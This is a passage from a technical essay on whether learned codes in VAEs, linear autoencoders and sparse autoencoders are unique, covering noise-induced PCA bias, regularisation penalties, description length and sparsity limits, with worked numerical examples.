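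The experiment also showed that most of the methods failed to make the code that people use independent. A VAE adds random noise to the code before decoding it, but people usually use the code without the noise. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy code less correlated but the noise-free code more correlated. The one exception was a method that penalised correlations in the noise-free code directly.

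In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions about seeds and model selection. The models are small by later standards, so the exact percentages are of historical interest, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

### Why variational autoencoders line up with particular directions

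A defender of these methods can reply that the theorem applies equally to all measure-preserving relabellings, while a real architecture and training procedure favour some over others. VAEs often produce codes whose axes match recognisable factors, far more often than random rotations of the code would. This seems odd at first because the standard prior, an isotropic Gaussian, has no preferred axes.

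Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the effect to the noise. The decoder receives each coordinate's mean μⱼ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σⱼ², so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Engineers chose this form for convenience. If the encoder could output any covariance matrix, we could rotate the means and the noise together, have the decoder undo the rotation, and leave the loss unchanged. With diagonal noise we usually can't, because the rotation introduces correlations between coordinates that the encoder can't represent.

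To see which rotation gives the lowest loss, consider a small region in which the decoder is nearly linear, and let cⱼ be the vector by which the output moves per unit of coordinate j. The noise then adds an expected squared error of

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + … + σ_d²‖c_d‖².

Shrinking the variances would reduce this error, but the VAE's penalty contains −log σⱼ² for each coordinate, which grows as the variance shrinks. If the total penalty from these logarithms is fixed, so is the product of the variances. The error is then smallest when coordinates with longer vectors get less noise, so that all the terms in the error sum are equal. This minimum error is proportional to a power of the product of the lengths ‖c₁‖‖c₂‖⋯‖c_d‖. Rotating the latent space changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the vectors span. The product of the lengths is never smaller than that volume and equals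 it exactly when the vectors are perpendicular, so perpendicular vectors minimise the error from the noise.

Rolínek and colleagues use the example of a decoder that maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). Its two columns have squared lengths of 50 and 3 and are not far from perpendicular. For a fixed product σ₁σ₂, the smallest possible noise error is 2√(50 × 3)σ₁σ₂ ≈ 24.5σ₁σ₂. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises this minimum to about 52.4σ₁σ₂. Both codes hold the same information and fit the prior equally well, but the rotated code's minimum noise error is more than twice as large.

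Their theorem states that perpendicular vectors minimise this part of the loss at every data point. It assumes that each coordinate is either nearly noise-free or ignored by the decoder, that the decoder is close to linear over the range of the noise, and that the rest of the loss stays fixed while the code rotates. The first assumption held up well in their experiments, where the simplified penalty it implies stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) derives a similar relationship and notes that other restrictions on the noise covariance would encourage other structures in the decoder.

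### Principal directions are not always factors

When the decoder is linear, the preference for perpendicular vectors can be enough to determine the code. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) prove in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a linear VAE, under the same simplified loss, performs principal component analysis (PCA). It aligns its coordinates with the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. If these directions have different variances, the code is unique up to the order and signs of its coordinates, as Allen (2024) also proves in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*. If two variances are equal, rotating the coordinates in the plane of those two directions gives an equally good code.

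But the principal directions need not match the directions in which the factors move the data. Suppose two independent factors a and b have equal variance and the data are x = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8). The factors' directions are 53 degrees apart, but principal directions must be perpendicular, and here they lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2). Projecting x onto them gives multiples of a + b and a − b. A linear VAE with little noise therefore learns an entangled code of the kind that independence was meant to exclude, while linear ICA would recover a and b from the same data if at most one of them were Gaussian.

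A nonlinear VAE follows the principal directions of the data in each small region rather than overall. Zietlow and colleagues used this to make the leading VAE-based methods fail. They slightly changed every image in two standard benchmarks, dSprites (simple white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room), adding a little variance in other directions while keeping the factors intact. Disentanglement scores dropped drastically for the VAEs but were unaffected for a non-variational method that uses the order of the inputs in time. The earlier success on these benchmarks thus depended on a match between their factors and their local principal directions. In its review of the field, *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) accepts the conclusion that the principal directions of the training data determine what a VAE disentangles.

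The most direct test of the mechanism is to remove the diagonal restriction and leave the prior unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues did this by allowing a full covariance matrix. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) instead used a normalising flow, an invertible network that can give the noise almost any shape. Both studies used β-VAEs and scored disentanglement from 0 to 1, but with different metrics, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

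| Study and data | Diagonal noise | Unrestricted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Rolínek and colleagues, square embedded linearly | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.31 |
| Rolínek and colleagues, square embedded nonlinearly | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Simon and colleagues, Shapes3D | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |

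Scores fell in every case, although a more flexible noise distribution should make it easier to match the independent prior. This is good evidence that independence alone did not produce the disentanglement. The full-covariance comparison is cleaner, since a flow changes the shape of the noise as well as its orientation. Even with diagonal noise, scores are low on dSprites and vary widely between seeds on Shapes3D, so the bias makes a disentangled code more likely but does not reliably produce one.

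Allen, in a version of his paper revised in April 2026, suggests why. He replaces the earlier approximations with an exact condition for the best noise covariance Σ at an input x:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − g(z))ᵀH].

Here J and H are the first and second derivatives of the decoder g, σ² is the model's assumed variance for reconstruction errors, and E is an average over the noisy codes for x. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero when the decoder's vectors are perpendicular. A diagonal Σ can satisfy the condition only if the off-diagonal entries of the full average are zero. These entries can average to zero without being zero at any single code, and the two terms can also cancel. Diagonal noise therefore pushes the decoder towards perpendicular vectors only on average, and only around codes that the data produce.

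### Whether perpendicular directions would be enough

Even a decoder with exactly perpendicular vectors can leave the code ambiguous. For data from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, the Cartesian coordinates of a point are independent, and changing each one moves the point perpendicular to the direction of the other. The same is true of its polar coordinates, radius and angle, so both codes meet the requirements even though each coordinate of one depends on both coordinates of the other.

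Buchholz and colleagues use polar coordinates to build such counterexamples for any smooth density that depends only on the radius. They regard these as special cases and conjecture that decoders with perpendicular vectors are typically identifiable. They prove only a local version, which assumes the decoder is known near the boundary of the code space. In that case, no smooth deformation of the decoder in the interior can preserve both the distribution of the data and the right angles. If the right angles don't have to be preserved, rotations that depend on the radius give infinitely many deformations that preserve the distribution.

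Allen separates the two codes by adding the condition that how far the output moves when coordinate i changes must depend only on coordinate i. Polar coordinates fail this condition because a change of angle moves points far from the origin more than points near it. With both conditions, and a density whose logarithm curves by different amounts in different directions, he proves that the factors are unique up to order and sign. The result applies only to data surfaces that we can flatten without stretching, like a rolled sheet of paper. The saddle-shaped sheet (u, v, uv) can't be flattened this way, so none of its codes meets the conditions. The result also excludes uniform densities, because their logarithms don't curve at all.

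Simon and colleagues claim a broader theorem that does not require independence. It requires that every combination of factor values be possible, that the vectors be perpendicular, and that the decoder meet technical conditions at the edges of the code space and when several factors change together. They tested it by training 720 normalising flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The flows consistently failed to recover the factors when trained only to fit the data. With an added penalty on non-perpendicular vectors, they fitted the data equally well and often came close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were dependent. However, the synthetic data was built with perpendicular factor directions, and nobody can check whether a collection of photographs has them when its factors are unknown.

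## What penalties on dimension and description length can fix

We could also ask for the smallest code that still reconstructs the data, measuring its size by the number of coordinates or the number of bits needed to send it.

### The number of coordinates

Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of dimension states that an open region of m-dimensional space is homeomorphic to an open region of n-dimensional space only if m = n. Invariance of domain implies that a continuous map from an open region of the plane to a line cannot be one-to-one. A continuous encoder therefore needs at least two latent coordinates for perfect reconstruction of the saddle-shaped sheet (u, v, uv), and two are enough. A penalty on extra coordinates rules out a redundant code such as (u, v, u + v). But the penalty is the same for (u, v), (u + v³, v) and every other homeomorphic relabelling of the plane, because they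 all have two coordinates.

Some data need more coordinates than they have dimensions. A circle is one-dimensional, because one angle locates any point on it, but we saw earlier that no continuous code with a single number can reconstruct it perfectly. For any such code, the difference between the codes of a point and its opposite changes sign when the point moves halfway round the circle, because the two points swap places. The code is continuous, so this difference must be zero somewhere along the way. There, two opposite points share a code, and the decoder returns the same output for both. On a circle of radius 1, these points are 2 apart, so the error for at least one of them is 1 or more.

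Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why Do Autoencoders Work?*, prove a general version for any compact, smooth k-dimensional surface without an edge. With k latent numbers, the worst error is at least the surface's reach, the distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the surface (1 for the unit circle). The region with large errors can miss every training point, so the training error may not show that a coordinate is missing. In their experiment, they trained an autoencoder with one latent number on 500 points from each of two interlocking circles. It cut both circles open and laid them side by side on the latent line, and a second run put them in the opposite order.

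The smallest workable number of coordinates only bounds the dimension of the data. *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume* (Chen and Fuge, 2024) cites Whitney's theorem that any smooth m-dimensional surface embeds in 2m dimensions. If the smallest smooth, lossless code has l coordinates, the dimension of the data is therefore between l/2 and l. For example, a circle and a disc both need two coordinates, although the circle has dimension 1 and the disc has dimension 2.

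These limits depend on continuity. Without it, an encoder can pack the point (0.12, 0.34) into the single number 0.1324 by interleaving the digits, and the decoder can recover both coordinates by reading alternate digits. This encoder is discontinuous. It sends (0.4999, 0) to 0.40909090 but (0.5, 0) to 0.5, and adding more nines to 0.4999 doesn't close the gap.

Even if the encoder and decoder must be continuous, one latent dimension is enough to encode a finite data set. For example, we could number 60,000 training images and use each image's number as its code. Every function on a finite set of points is continuous, and a large enough network can fill in values between them. Brouwer's theorem therefore constrains codes for the whole surface from which the data supposedly come, but not codes for the training set alone.

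### Linear autoencoders, one penalty at a time

For a linear autoencoder, we can work out exactly which relabellings each penalty removes. Let W₁ be the encoder matrix and W₂ the decoder matrix, with k latent coordinates. Minimising the reconstruction error determines the space spanned by the decoder's columns, which contains the k directions of greatest variance. It doesn't determine the axes within that space, because any invertible linear relabelling of the latent coordinates is still possible.

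*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studies an equal L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder matrices, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where the norms are sums of squared weights. In the simplest case, the encoder and decoder are single numbers w₁ and w₂, and there is one data point x with x² = 4. Without the penalty, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is optimal. With λ = 1, the only optimal pairs are w₁ = w₂ = √0.75 and w₁ = w₂ = −√0.75. The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction to three quarters of x.

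Stretching a coordinate increases the penalty because one weight's square grows by more than the other's shrinks. For example, doubling a coordinate changes the encoder and decoder weights from (1, 1) to (2, ½), which raises the sum of squares from 2 to 4.25. Rotations and reflections don't change this sum, so with several coordinates they all remain possible. Kunin and colleagues prove that no other ambiguity remains, provided that the variances along the principal directions differ and exceed λ.

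This work began with Plaut's 2018 claim that linear autoencoders reveal the principal directions through the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, of the decoder matrix. That shouldn't be possible if the latent code can be transformed by any invertible matrix. Kunin and colleagues read the source code and saw that Plaut had trained with an L2 penalty, a common default, which had removed most of that freedom. Plaut retracted the theorem, but the observation was right for penalised models.

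The remaining rotations disappear if each coordinate has a different penalty. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) uses penalties λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λ_k. A coordinate with penalty λ that carries a direction of variance σ² contributes 2λ − λ²/σ² to the smallest possible loss. Suppose the penalties are 0.1 and 0.5 and the variances are 4 and 1. Giving the larger variance to the coordinate with the smaller penalty leads to a loss of about 0.95, and the opposite arrangement leads to about 1.13. Bao and colleagues prove that the best solution puts the principal components in order of variance, one per coordinate, and that only their signs are free. This result holds when the k variances all differ and the largest penalty is smaller than the smallest variance.

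Nested dropout finds the same directions by picking a random cut-off at each training step and setting all later coordinates to zero. This trains the first coordinate to reconstruct as much as possible alone, the first two to reconstruct as much as possible together, and so on. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) proves that this makes a partly linear autoencoder equivalent to PCA. We still have to fix the scale of each coordinate separately, because doubling a coordinate and halving its decoder column leaves every truncated reconstruction unchanged.

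| Requirements on a linear autoencoder | Freedom left when the variances differ |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | Any invertible matrix |
| Equal L2 penalties | Rotations and reflections |
| Unequal L2 penalties | Signs |
| Nested dropout with fixed scales | Signs |

Training may stop long before it reaches the unique answer. Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent quickly finds the right space but then turns the axes very slowly, because the loss is almost flat in the direction of rotation and much steeper in others. Their lower bound on the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the optimum is about 38 for five coordinates with variances 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and about 583 for ten coordinates with variances from 10 down to 1. The reconstruction error barely changes as the axes turn, so a researcher who watches only the loss could stop early with the wrong axes. Bao and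 colleagues sped up the search considerably by adding a rotation term to the gradient update.

### Why principal components need not be the factors

Even the correct principal components may not be the factors that generated the data. In the linear VAE example of the previous section, the components mixed two factors whose directions were not perpendicular.

Principal components also depend on the units of measurement. Suppose two measurements x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, with correlation 0.5. The principal components are proportional to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If we record x₁ in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100, and the first component gives x₁ about 20 times as much weight as x₂. The component is then close to x₁ alone, even though the process that generated the data has not changed. The penalties make the code unique by ranking directions by variance, so the code recovers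 the true factors only if they happen to lie along those directions.

### Least Volume and nonlinear autoencoders

Chen and Fuge extend this kind of penalty to nonlinear autoencoders. Their Least Volume method minimises the product of the standard deviations of the latent coordinates, σ₁σ₂⋯σ_m, which is the volume of a box whose sides match the spread of the codes along each axis. A flat sheet of paper fits in a much thinner box than a curved one. If the flat sheet lies along the axes, at least one side has length zero, so we can drop the corresponding coordinate.

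Penalizing the sum of standard deviations wouldn't always flatten the codes. For example, codes could be spread evenly along a straight segment on one axis or along three quarters of a unit circle, both of length 3π/2. The segment has standard deviations of about 1.36 and 0. If the arc is symmetric about the horizontal axis, its standard deviations are about 0.55 and 0.78. The arc has the smaller sum, 1.33 compared with 1.36, but only the segment has a product of zero.

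The method also needs a limit on the decoder. Otherwise rescaling the codes could shrink the box without flattening anything, just as it can shrink an L1 penalty. Chen and Fuge prevent this with a Lipschitz bound, which requires

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ K‖z − z′‖

for every pair of codes z and z′. Any direction in which the data vary a lot must then keep a large spread in the latent space. Coordinates with little spread are safe to remove. Fixing a set of coordinates at their means increases the average reconstruction distance by at most K times the square root of the sum of their variances. With K = 1, removing three coordinates with standard deviations of 0.01 adds at most 0.017.

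Chen and Fuge tested the method on synthetic pictures of a coloured circle with five varying properties, on handwritten digits and on small photographs. At acceptable reconstruction errors, the volume penalty left fewer latent dimensions than either of two L1 penalties or a penalty based on Student's t-distribution. Coordinates with a larger spread also tended to matter more for reconstruction. When Chen and Fuge removed the Lipschitz bound, the spreads shrank by orders of magnitude but the number of dimensions hardly fell.

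These experiments support using Least Volume to reduce and rank coordinates, but not to find factors. The method depends on the freedom to relabel, because flattening a curved set of codes is itself a relabelling. In the linear case with K = 1, Chen and Fuge prove that it recovers the principal components, so it shares their weaknesses. For example, if the data form a flat square with evenly spread factors a and b, both (a, b) and its 45-degree rotation have a variance of 1/12 in each coordinate and therefore the same volume, although only (a, b) is disentangled.

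For a finite training set, the penalty alone does not determine even the number of dimensions. A long curve can pass through every training point, and a decoder that follows the curve at constant speed satisfies the bound with one coordinate (K = 1). The useful results must therefore come partly from training's tendency to find smoother codes.

### Mutual information cannot choose between relabellings

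We can measure how much information a code carries about its input instead of counting the code's coordinates. The mutual information I(x; z) is the average number of bits that z gives about x. This is usually infinite for continuous data and a noise-free code that varies continuously, so researchers penalise the information in a noisy code.

If h is an invertible relabelling of a noisy code z, then I(x; h(z)) = I(x; z). Processing z can't add information about x, so I(x; h(z)) ≤ I(x; z), and because h⁻¹ recovers z from h(z), the reverse inequality also holds. For example, a Gaussian coordinate with signal variance 15 and noise variance 1 carries ½log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. Doubling the noisy coordinate raises the variances to 60 and 4, but their ratio is unchanged, so it still carries 2 bits. Two such independent coordinates carry 4 bits in total, and any invertible mixing preserves that total,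 even if it entangles them.

Relabelling before we add the noise, by contrast, can change the mutual information. If we double the signal and then add noise of variance 1, the coordinate carries about 2.97 bits. Fixing the form of the noise can therefore favour some codes, which is how diagonal noise gives VAEs their preferred directions. But if the noise can take whatever form the relabelling requires, a penalty on mutual information is the same for all the relabelled codes.

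### Description length and the choosing problem

Description length is the number of bits in a message that lets a receiver reconstruct the data to within a set tolerance. The message contains the codes for all the inputs and the decoder. A relabelling can change the message's length because the length depends on the precision of each coordinate and the instructions for decoding.

Suppose u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the receiver must recover it to within 0.01. We can divide the range into 50 equal cells and send the cell number, which takes log₂50 ≈ 5.6 bits. If the code is u/1000, the cells must be 1,000 times smaller but there are still 50 of them, so shrinking the code no longer reduces the number of bits. If the code is u³, values of u from 0 to 0.02 fall between 0 and 0.000008. Equal cells must then be 0.000008 wide, which makes 125,000 cells, and sending the cell number takes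 about 17 bits. Cells of unequal width could bring this back to 5.6 bits, but the decoder would still need instructions for taking a cube root.

For SAEs, description length offers a way to choose between different codes for the same activation. Researchers usually explain an activation by finding its code and reading the labels of the active atoms, which assumes that the activation has one best code. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the point (4, 4) has the codes (4, 4, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Both reconstruct it exactly with an L0 of 2, so reconstruction error and L0 give no reason to prefer either. If the atoms are labeled "French", "legal" and "recipe", researchers would read the first code as French legal text and the second as a French recipe.

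Description length can break the tie if some values are more common than others. An efficient scheme uses −log₂p bits for a value with probability p. Suppose the first coordinate is 4 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability 1/16, the second is 4 with probability ¼ and 0 with probability ½, and the third is 0 with probability ½ and 5 with probability ⅛. Then (4, 4, 0) takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits and (1, 0, 5) takes 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, so description length favors (4, 4, 0). An L1 penalty favors (1, 0, 5), because its norm is 6 and the norm of (4, 4, 0) is 8.

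However, these probabilities depend on the choice of code, because they come from the codes that the encoder already assigns. If the encoder usually wrote such points in the second way, 1 and 5 would become common values and the second code would take fewer bits. We therefore have to compare the total message lengths of whole encoders, and two encoders with different conventions can still have the same total.

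### What the description-length experiments found

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that reconstruct well enough. They call it an MDL-SAE, after the minimal description length principle. For a rough comparison, they bound the length of one code by L0 × (B + log₂D), where L0 is the number of non-zero values in the code, B is the number of bits for each of those values, and D is the number of atoms. The log₂D term is the number of bits needed to identify each active atom.

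They apply the formula to an SAE for the language model GPT-2 that has 25,000 atoms, about 65 of them active at a time. With B = 7, a code takes about 1,405 bits, while sending the 768 original activation values at the same precision takes 5,376. The sparsest option is a dictionary with a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, for which they report 13,993 bits. That figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but its lead over the sparsest option is much smaller than published. It also loses some information, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two lose none.

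These figures leave out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by noting that the decoder's length stays fixed as the data set grows. At 8 bits per weight, the SAE's decoder takes about 154 million bits, as much as the codes for roughly 109,000 tokens, so its share becomes small for much larger data sets. But a dictionary that stores every activation grows by 768 weights, or 6,144 bits, with each new activation. This growth is a stronger reason to reject the dictionary than the length of its codes.

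Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels but the same reconstruction error, and rounded each non-zero coordinate to about 5 bits. The widest and sparsest SAEs learnt atoms that looked like whole digits, while the narrowest and densest learnt small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learnt atoms like pen strokes, which different digits could share.

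This result is encouraging because L0 alone would have favoured the whole digits. But Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the atoms by eye, on one simple data set whose true factors nobody knows. They also used description length to choose between settings, which doesn't show whether two seeds with the chosen setting learn the same strokes.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also explain when a large dictionary should split features. Suppose that properties A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one atom for each, or three atoms for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-atom code always has the lower L0. But if A and B are independent, the three-atom code takes 0.95 bits per input and the two-atom code takes 0.94. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-atom code takes 0.69 bits and the two-atom code still takes 0.94. A separate atom for the combination therefore shortens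 the description only when the combination is common enough.

### Whether the choice depends on the coding scheme

All these lengths assume a particular way of encoding the message, and changing the encoding can change which features give the shortest description. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, 20% of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. If we encode each atom separately, atoms for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94 bits per input, while atoms for "animal" and "bird" take 1.19. If we instead mention birds only after saying that the input concerns an animal, the second pair takes only 0.92 bits, less than the first. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this example to argue for hierarchical SAEs.

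The coloured shapes from the first section make the dependence clearer. We assume that all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, and compare the true six-atom dictionary with the nine-atom alternative.

| Coding scheme | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| List the active atoms | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Say separately whether each atom is active | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
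| Use the best scheme for the whole code | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The nine-atom code is shorter under the first two schemes. Under the best scheme for the whole code, the two codes have equal length, because each is a relabelling of the other and both have nine equally likely values. The same holds for any invertible relabelling of a discrete code. The total description is then shorter with the true dictionary, because its decoder stores six vectors instead of nine.

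The decoder's length depends in turn on the language we write it in. A language with a built-in instruction for h⁻¹ could make the relabelled decoder as short as the original. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. A standard defence is that this change becomes negligible as data accumulate, but that requires the difference between the two codes' total lengths to grow with the data. If both codes use the same number of bits per input, that difference is also fixed, so more data can't make it outweigh the choice of language.

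When the aim is a readable code, there is a reasonable argument for counting the bits of each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can understand a code only if they can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations, a property they call independent additivity. But for the coloured shapes, this scheme selects the nine combinations, even though the network built its vectors from six factors.

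## Sparsity penalties when the decoder is flexible

A sparsity penalty depends on the axes of the latent space, so it can rule out relabellings that leave mutual information unchanged. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises L0 from 1 to 2 and L1 from 1 to 1.41. But many other relabellings don't raise the penalty, and a flexible enough decoder can undo them.

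### Scale

The simplest of these is the rescaling from the first section, which shrinks L1 by dividing every code by a constant that the decoder then multiplies back. Training can rescale a dense code as easily as a sparse one, so the penalty no longer favors the sparse code. Lu and colleagues note that the problem generally persists in deeper decoders. L0 avoids this problem because rescaling never turns a non-zero coordinate into zero.

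One remedy adds the sum of the squared decoder weights to the loss. Suppose a decoder with a single weight w must reconstruct x = 2 from a positive coordinate z, so wz = 2, and the total penalty is z + w². The minimum is 3, at z = 2 and w = 1. Halving the code doubles the weight and raises the total to 5. Extra layers weaken this remedy. If the code shrinks by a factor of 100, a linear decoder needs weights 100 times larger, and their squares grow 10,000-fold. With two weight layers and a ReLU between them, the weights in each layer need to be only 10 times larger, with the first layer's biases divided by 10, so the squared weights grow only 100-fold.

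Another remedy fixes the length of every atom at 1. This settles the scale of each coordinate if the decoder is linear. In a deeper decoder, fixing the columns of the first layer achieves little, because the later layers can still grow. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, therefore leave the decoder alone and put a floor under the spread of each coordinate. If sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j across a batch of inputs, they add

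β · max(0, T − sⱼ)²

to the loss for each coordinate. With T = 1 and β = 10, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.2 costs 6.4, and one with a standard deviation above 1 costs nothing.

Even with the floor, the L1 penalty is lower when a coordinate is rarely active. A coordinate that equals v on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest has a standard deviation of v√(p(1 − p)) and an average absolute value of pv. If the standard deviation is 1, the average absolute value is 1 for a coordinate active on half the inputs and 0.1 for one active on one input in 101.

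However, the best code for one image now depends on the other images in the batch, so Evtimova and LeCun also train an encoder to predict the codes from single images. On handwritten digits and patches of natural images, their linear decoders performed about as well as decoders with fixed-length atoms. Decoders with one hidden layer reconstructed images better than linear ones, and from sparser codes. The floor thus makes it practical to train a deep sparse autoencoder, but it only sets a minimum on how much each coordinate varies.

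Shrinking the code has no benefit under TopK, because dividing all the coordinates by the same number doesn't change which k are largest. TopK therefore leaves the scale of the code undetermined. Lu and colleagues add that TopK gives every input the same number of active coordinates, however simple or complex the input is.

### Mixing coordinates within a support

Even an exact limit on L0 allows a flexible decoder to mix the coordinates that are active together. Take codes with two positive coordinates, and let ρ be a code's distance from (2, 2). If ρ is less than 1, rotate the code around (2, 2) by the angle π(1 − ρ). Otherwise, leave it unchanged. The code (2.5, 2) has ρ = ½, so it makes a quarter turn to (2, 2.5).

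Like the earlier rotation of a disc inside the unit square, this map is a homeomorphism. Both coordinates lie between 1 and 3 everywhere in the disc, so both stay active. Because no support changes, neither an L0 limit nor a TopK rule can exclude the new code. Suppose the original coordinates are the size and brightness of an object. Increasing the size from 2 to 2.5 at brightness 2 changes only the first coordinate of the original code, but it changes the new code from (2, 2) to (2, 2.5), where only the second coordinate differs.

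The rotation can change the L1 penalty on an individual code. For example, it moves (2.5, 2.5) to about (1.91, 2.70), which lowers the L1 norm from 5 to 4.61. But if the codes are spread evenly over the disc, they remain so after the rotation, because it preserves area. The average L1 norm is therefore 4 before and after. A variance floor, or any other penalty that we can compute from the distribution of codes, is also unchanged. Uniform codes make the arithmetic easy, but Buchholz and colleagues note that we can build measure-preserving maps that mix the coordinates for any smooth density. Under the rule from Xi and Bloem-Reddy, a sparsity penalty restricts the distribution of codes, and these relabellings remain possible unless the model also restricts the decoder.

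Each support (the set of active coordinates) can have its own rotation. With 1,000 coordinates and at most two active at a time, there are 499,500 possible pairs. The first coordinate could encode size when active with the second, and a mixture of size and texture when active with the third.

A limit on the decoder's steepness can exclude some of this mixing. Near the edge of the disc, the rotation stretches small steps by a factor of up to 3.4, and so does its inverse, which the new decoder has to apply. If we replace the angle π(1 − ρ) with 0.1(1 − ρ), the factor is at most about 1.05. The limit therefore still allows some mixing, though less, unless the original decoder is already at the limit.

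Linear relabellings are much easier to exclude. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses a result for the case where only invertible linear relabellings are possible. Under certain assumptions about the codes, a relabelling of this kind that doesn't raise the average L0 can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. For example, replacing (z₁, z₂) with (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) sends (3, 0) to (3, 3). This map raises the average L0 if inputs with one active coordinate are common and the values of codes with two active coordinates are spread continuously. The rotation inside the disc avoids this increase because it leaves the axes unchanged.

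The extra freedom does not necessarily make a code harder to interpret. The 2025 post *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* describes a sparse layer placed between lower-dimensional layers that were not sparse. The resulting features were at least as interpretable as those of standard SAEs. Since a deeper decoder can compensate for more relabellings, interpretable features are weak evidence that a code is unique.

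### What an exact limit does determine

If the encoder is continuous and reconstruction is perfect, an exact L0 limit can still determine the codes up to reordering and increasing rescalings of the coordinates, such as cubing. Suppose each code has at most one non-zero coordinate, no coordinate is negative, and the data fill every half-axis from the origin outwards. The codes then form a star with one ray per coordinate. If the star has three or more rays, removing the origin leaves at least three separate pieces, while removing any other point leaves two. A homeomorphism preserves the number of pieces, so it must send the origin to itself and each ray to a whole ray. It must be increasing along each ray because it is continuous, one-to-one and fixes zero.

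With two coordinates, the star is a bent line, and we can slide the codes along it. Sliding every code one unit towards the first half-axis sends (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0), so the support of that input's code changes from the second coordinate to the first.

The codes also have to fill the half-axes. If the codes on three half-axes all lie between 1 and 2, they form three separate segments. We could leave the first segment where it is and move the other two onto its axis, from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6. Every code would still have an L0 of 1, but two of the coordinates would never be active.

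Signed coordinates allow more relabellings because each one contributes two rays. Suppose one coordinate runs from cold to hot and another from dark to bright. A relabelling can put "hot" and "dark" on opposite halves of one coordinate, and "cold" and "bright" on opposite halves of the other. Only 8 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four rays keep the original pairs together.

The k = 1 case applies to few data sets, because it requires the data to consist of curves that meet at one point. For k = 2, the limit determines the supports but not the values within them, provided there are at least four non-negative coordinates and the data fill the quarter-plane of every pair. The codes in which only the first coordinate is active form a half-line where three or more quarter-planes meet, like pages at the spine of a book. Points inside a page have a neighbourhood homeomorphic to a flat disc, while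 points on a spine do not, so a relabelling must send spines to spines and pages to pages. Every input therefore keeps its support, up to one reordering of the coordinates, but the rotation around (2, 2) is still possible within a page. With only three coordinates, two pages meet at each spine and form one bent sheet, so even the supports can change.

TopK weakens these guarantees because its output jumps when two coordinates tie for Kth largest. Suppose the data are numbers x between 0 and 1, and the encoder keeps the larger of 1 − x and x. It encodes 0.55 as (0, 0.55). An encoder that uses 1.2 − x instead of 1 − x encodes the same input as (0.65, 0), because the switch has moved from x = 0.5 to x = 0.6. A flexible decoder can recover x exactly from either code. Training can therefore split a continuous range of inputs at different points, and the supports depend on where the split falls.

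### One coordinate for each training example

A code can also be almost as sparse as possible without representing how the inputs are related. Suppose there are N different training examples and N coordinates. The encoder gives example i a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the decoder looks up the example. Reconstruction is perfect and every code has an L0 of 1. The average L0 could be only slightly lower, since only one example can have the all-zero code. But no two examples share an active coordinate, and their codes are always √2 apart, so two photographs of the same face are as far apart as a face and a bridge.

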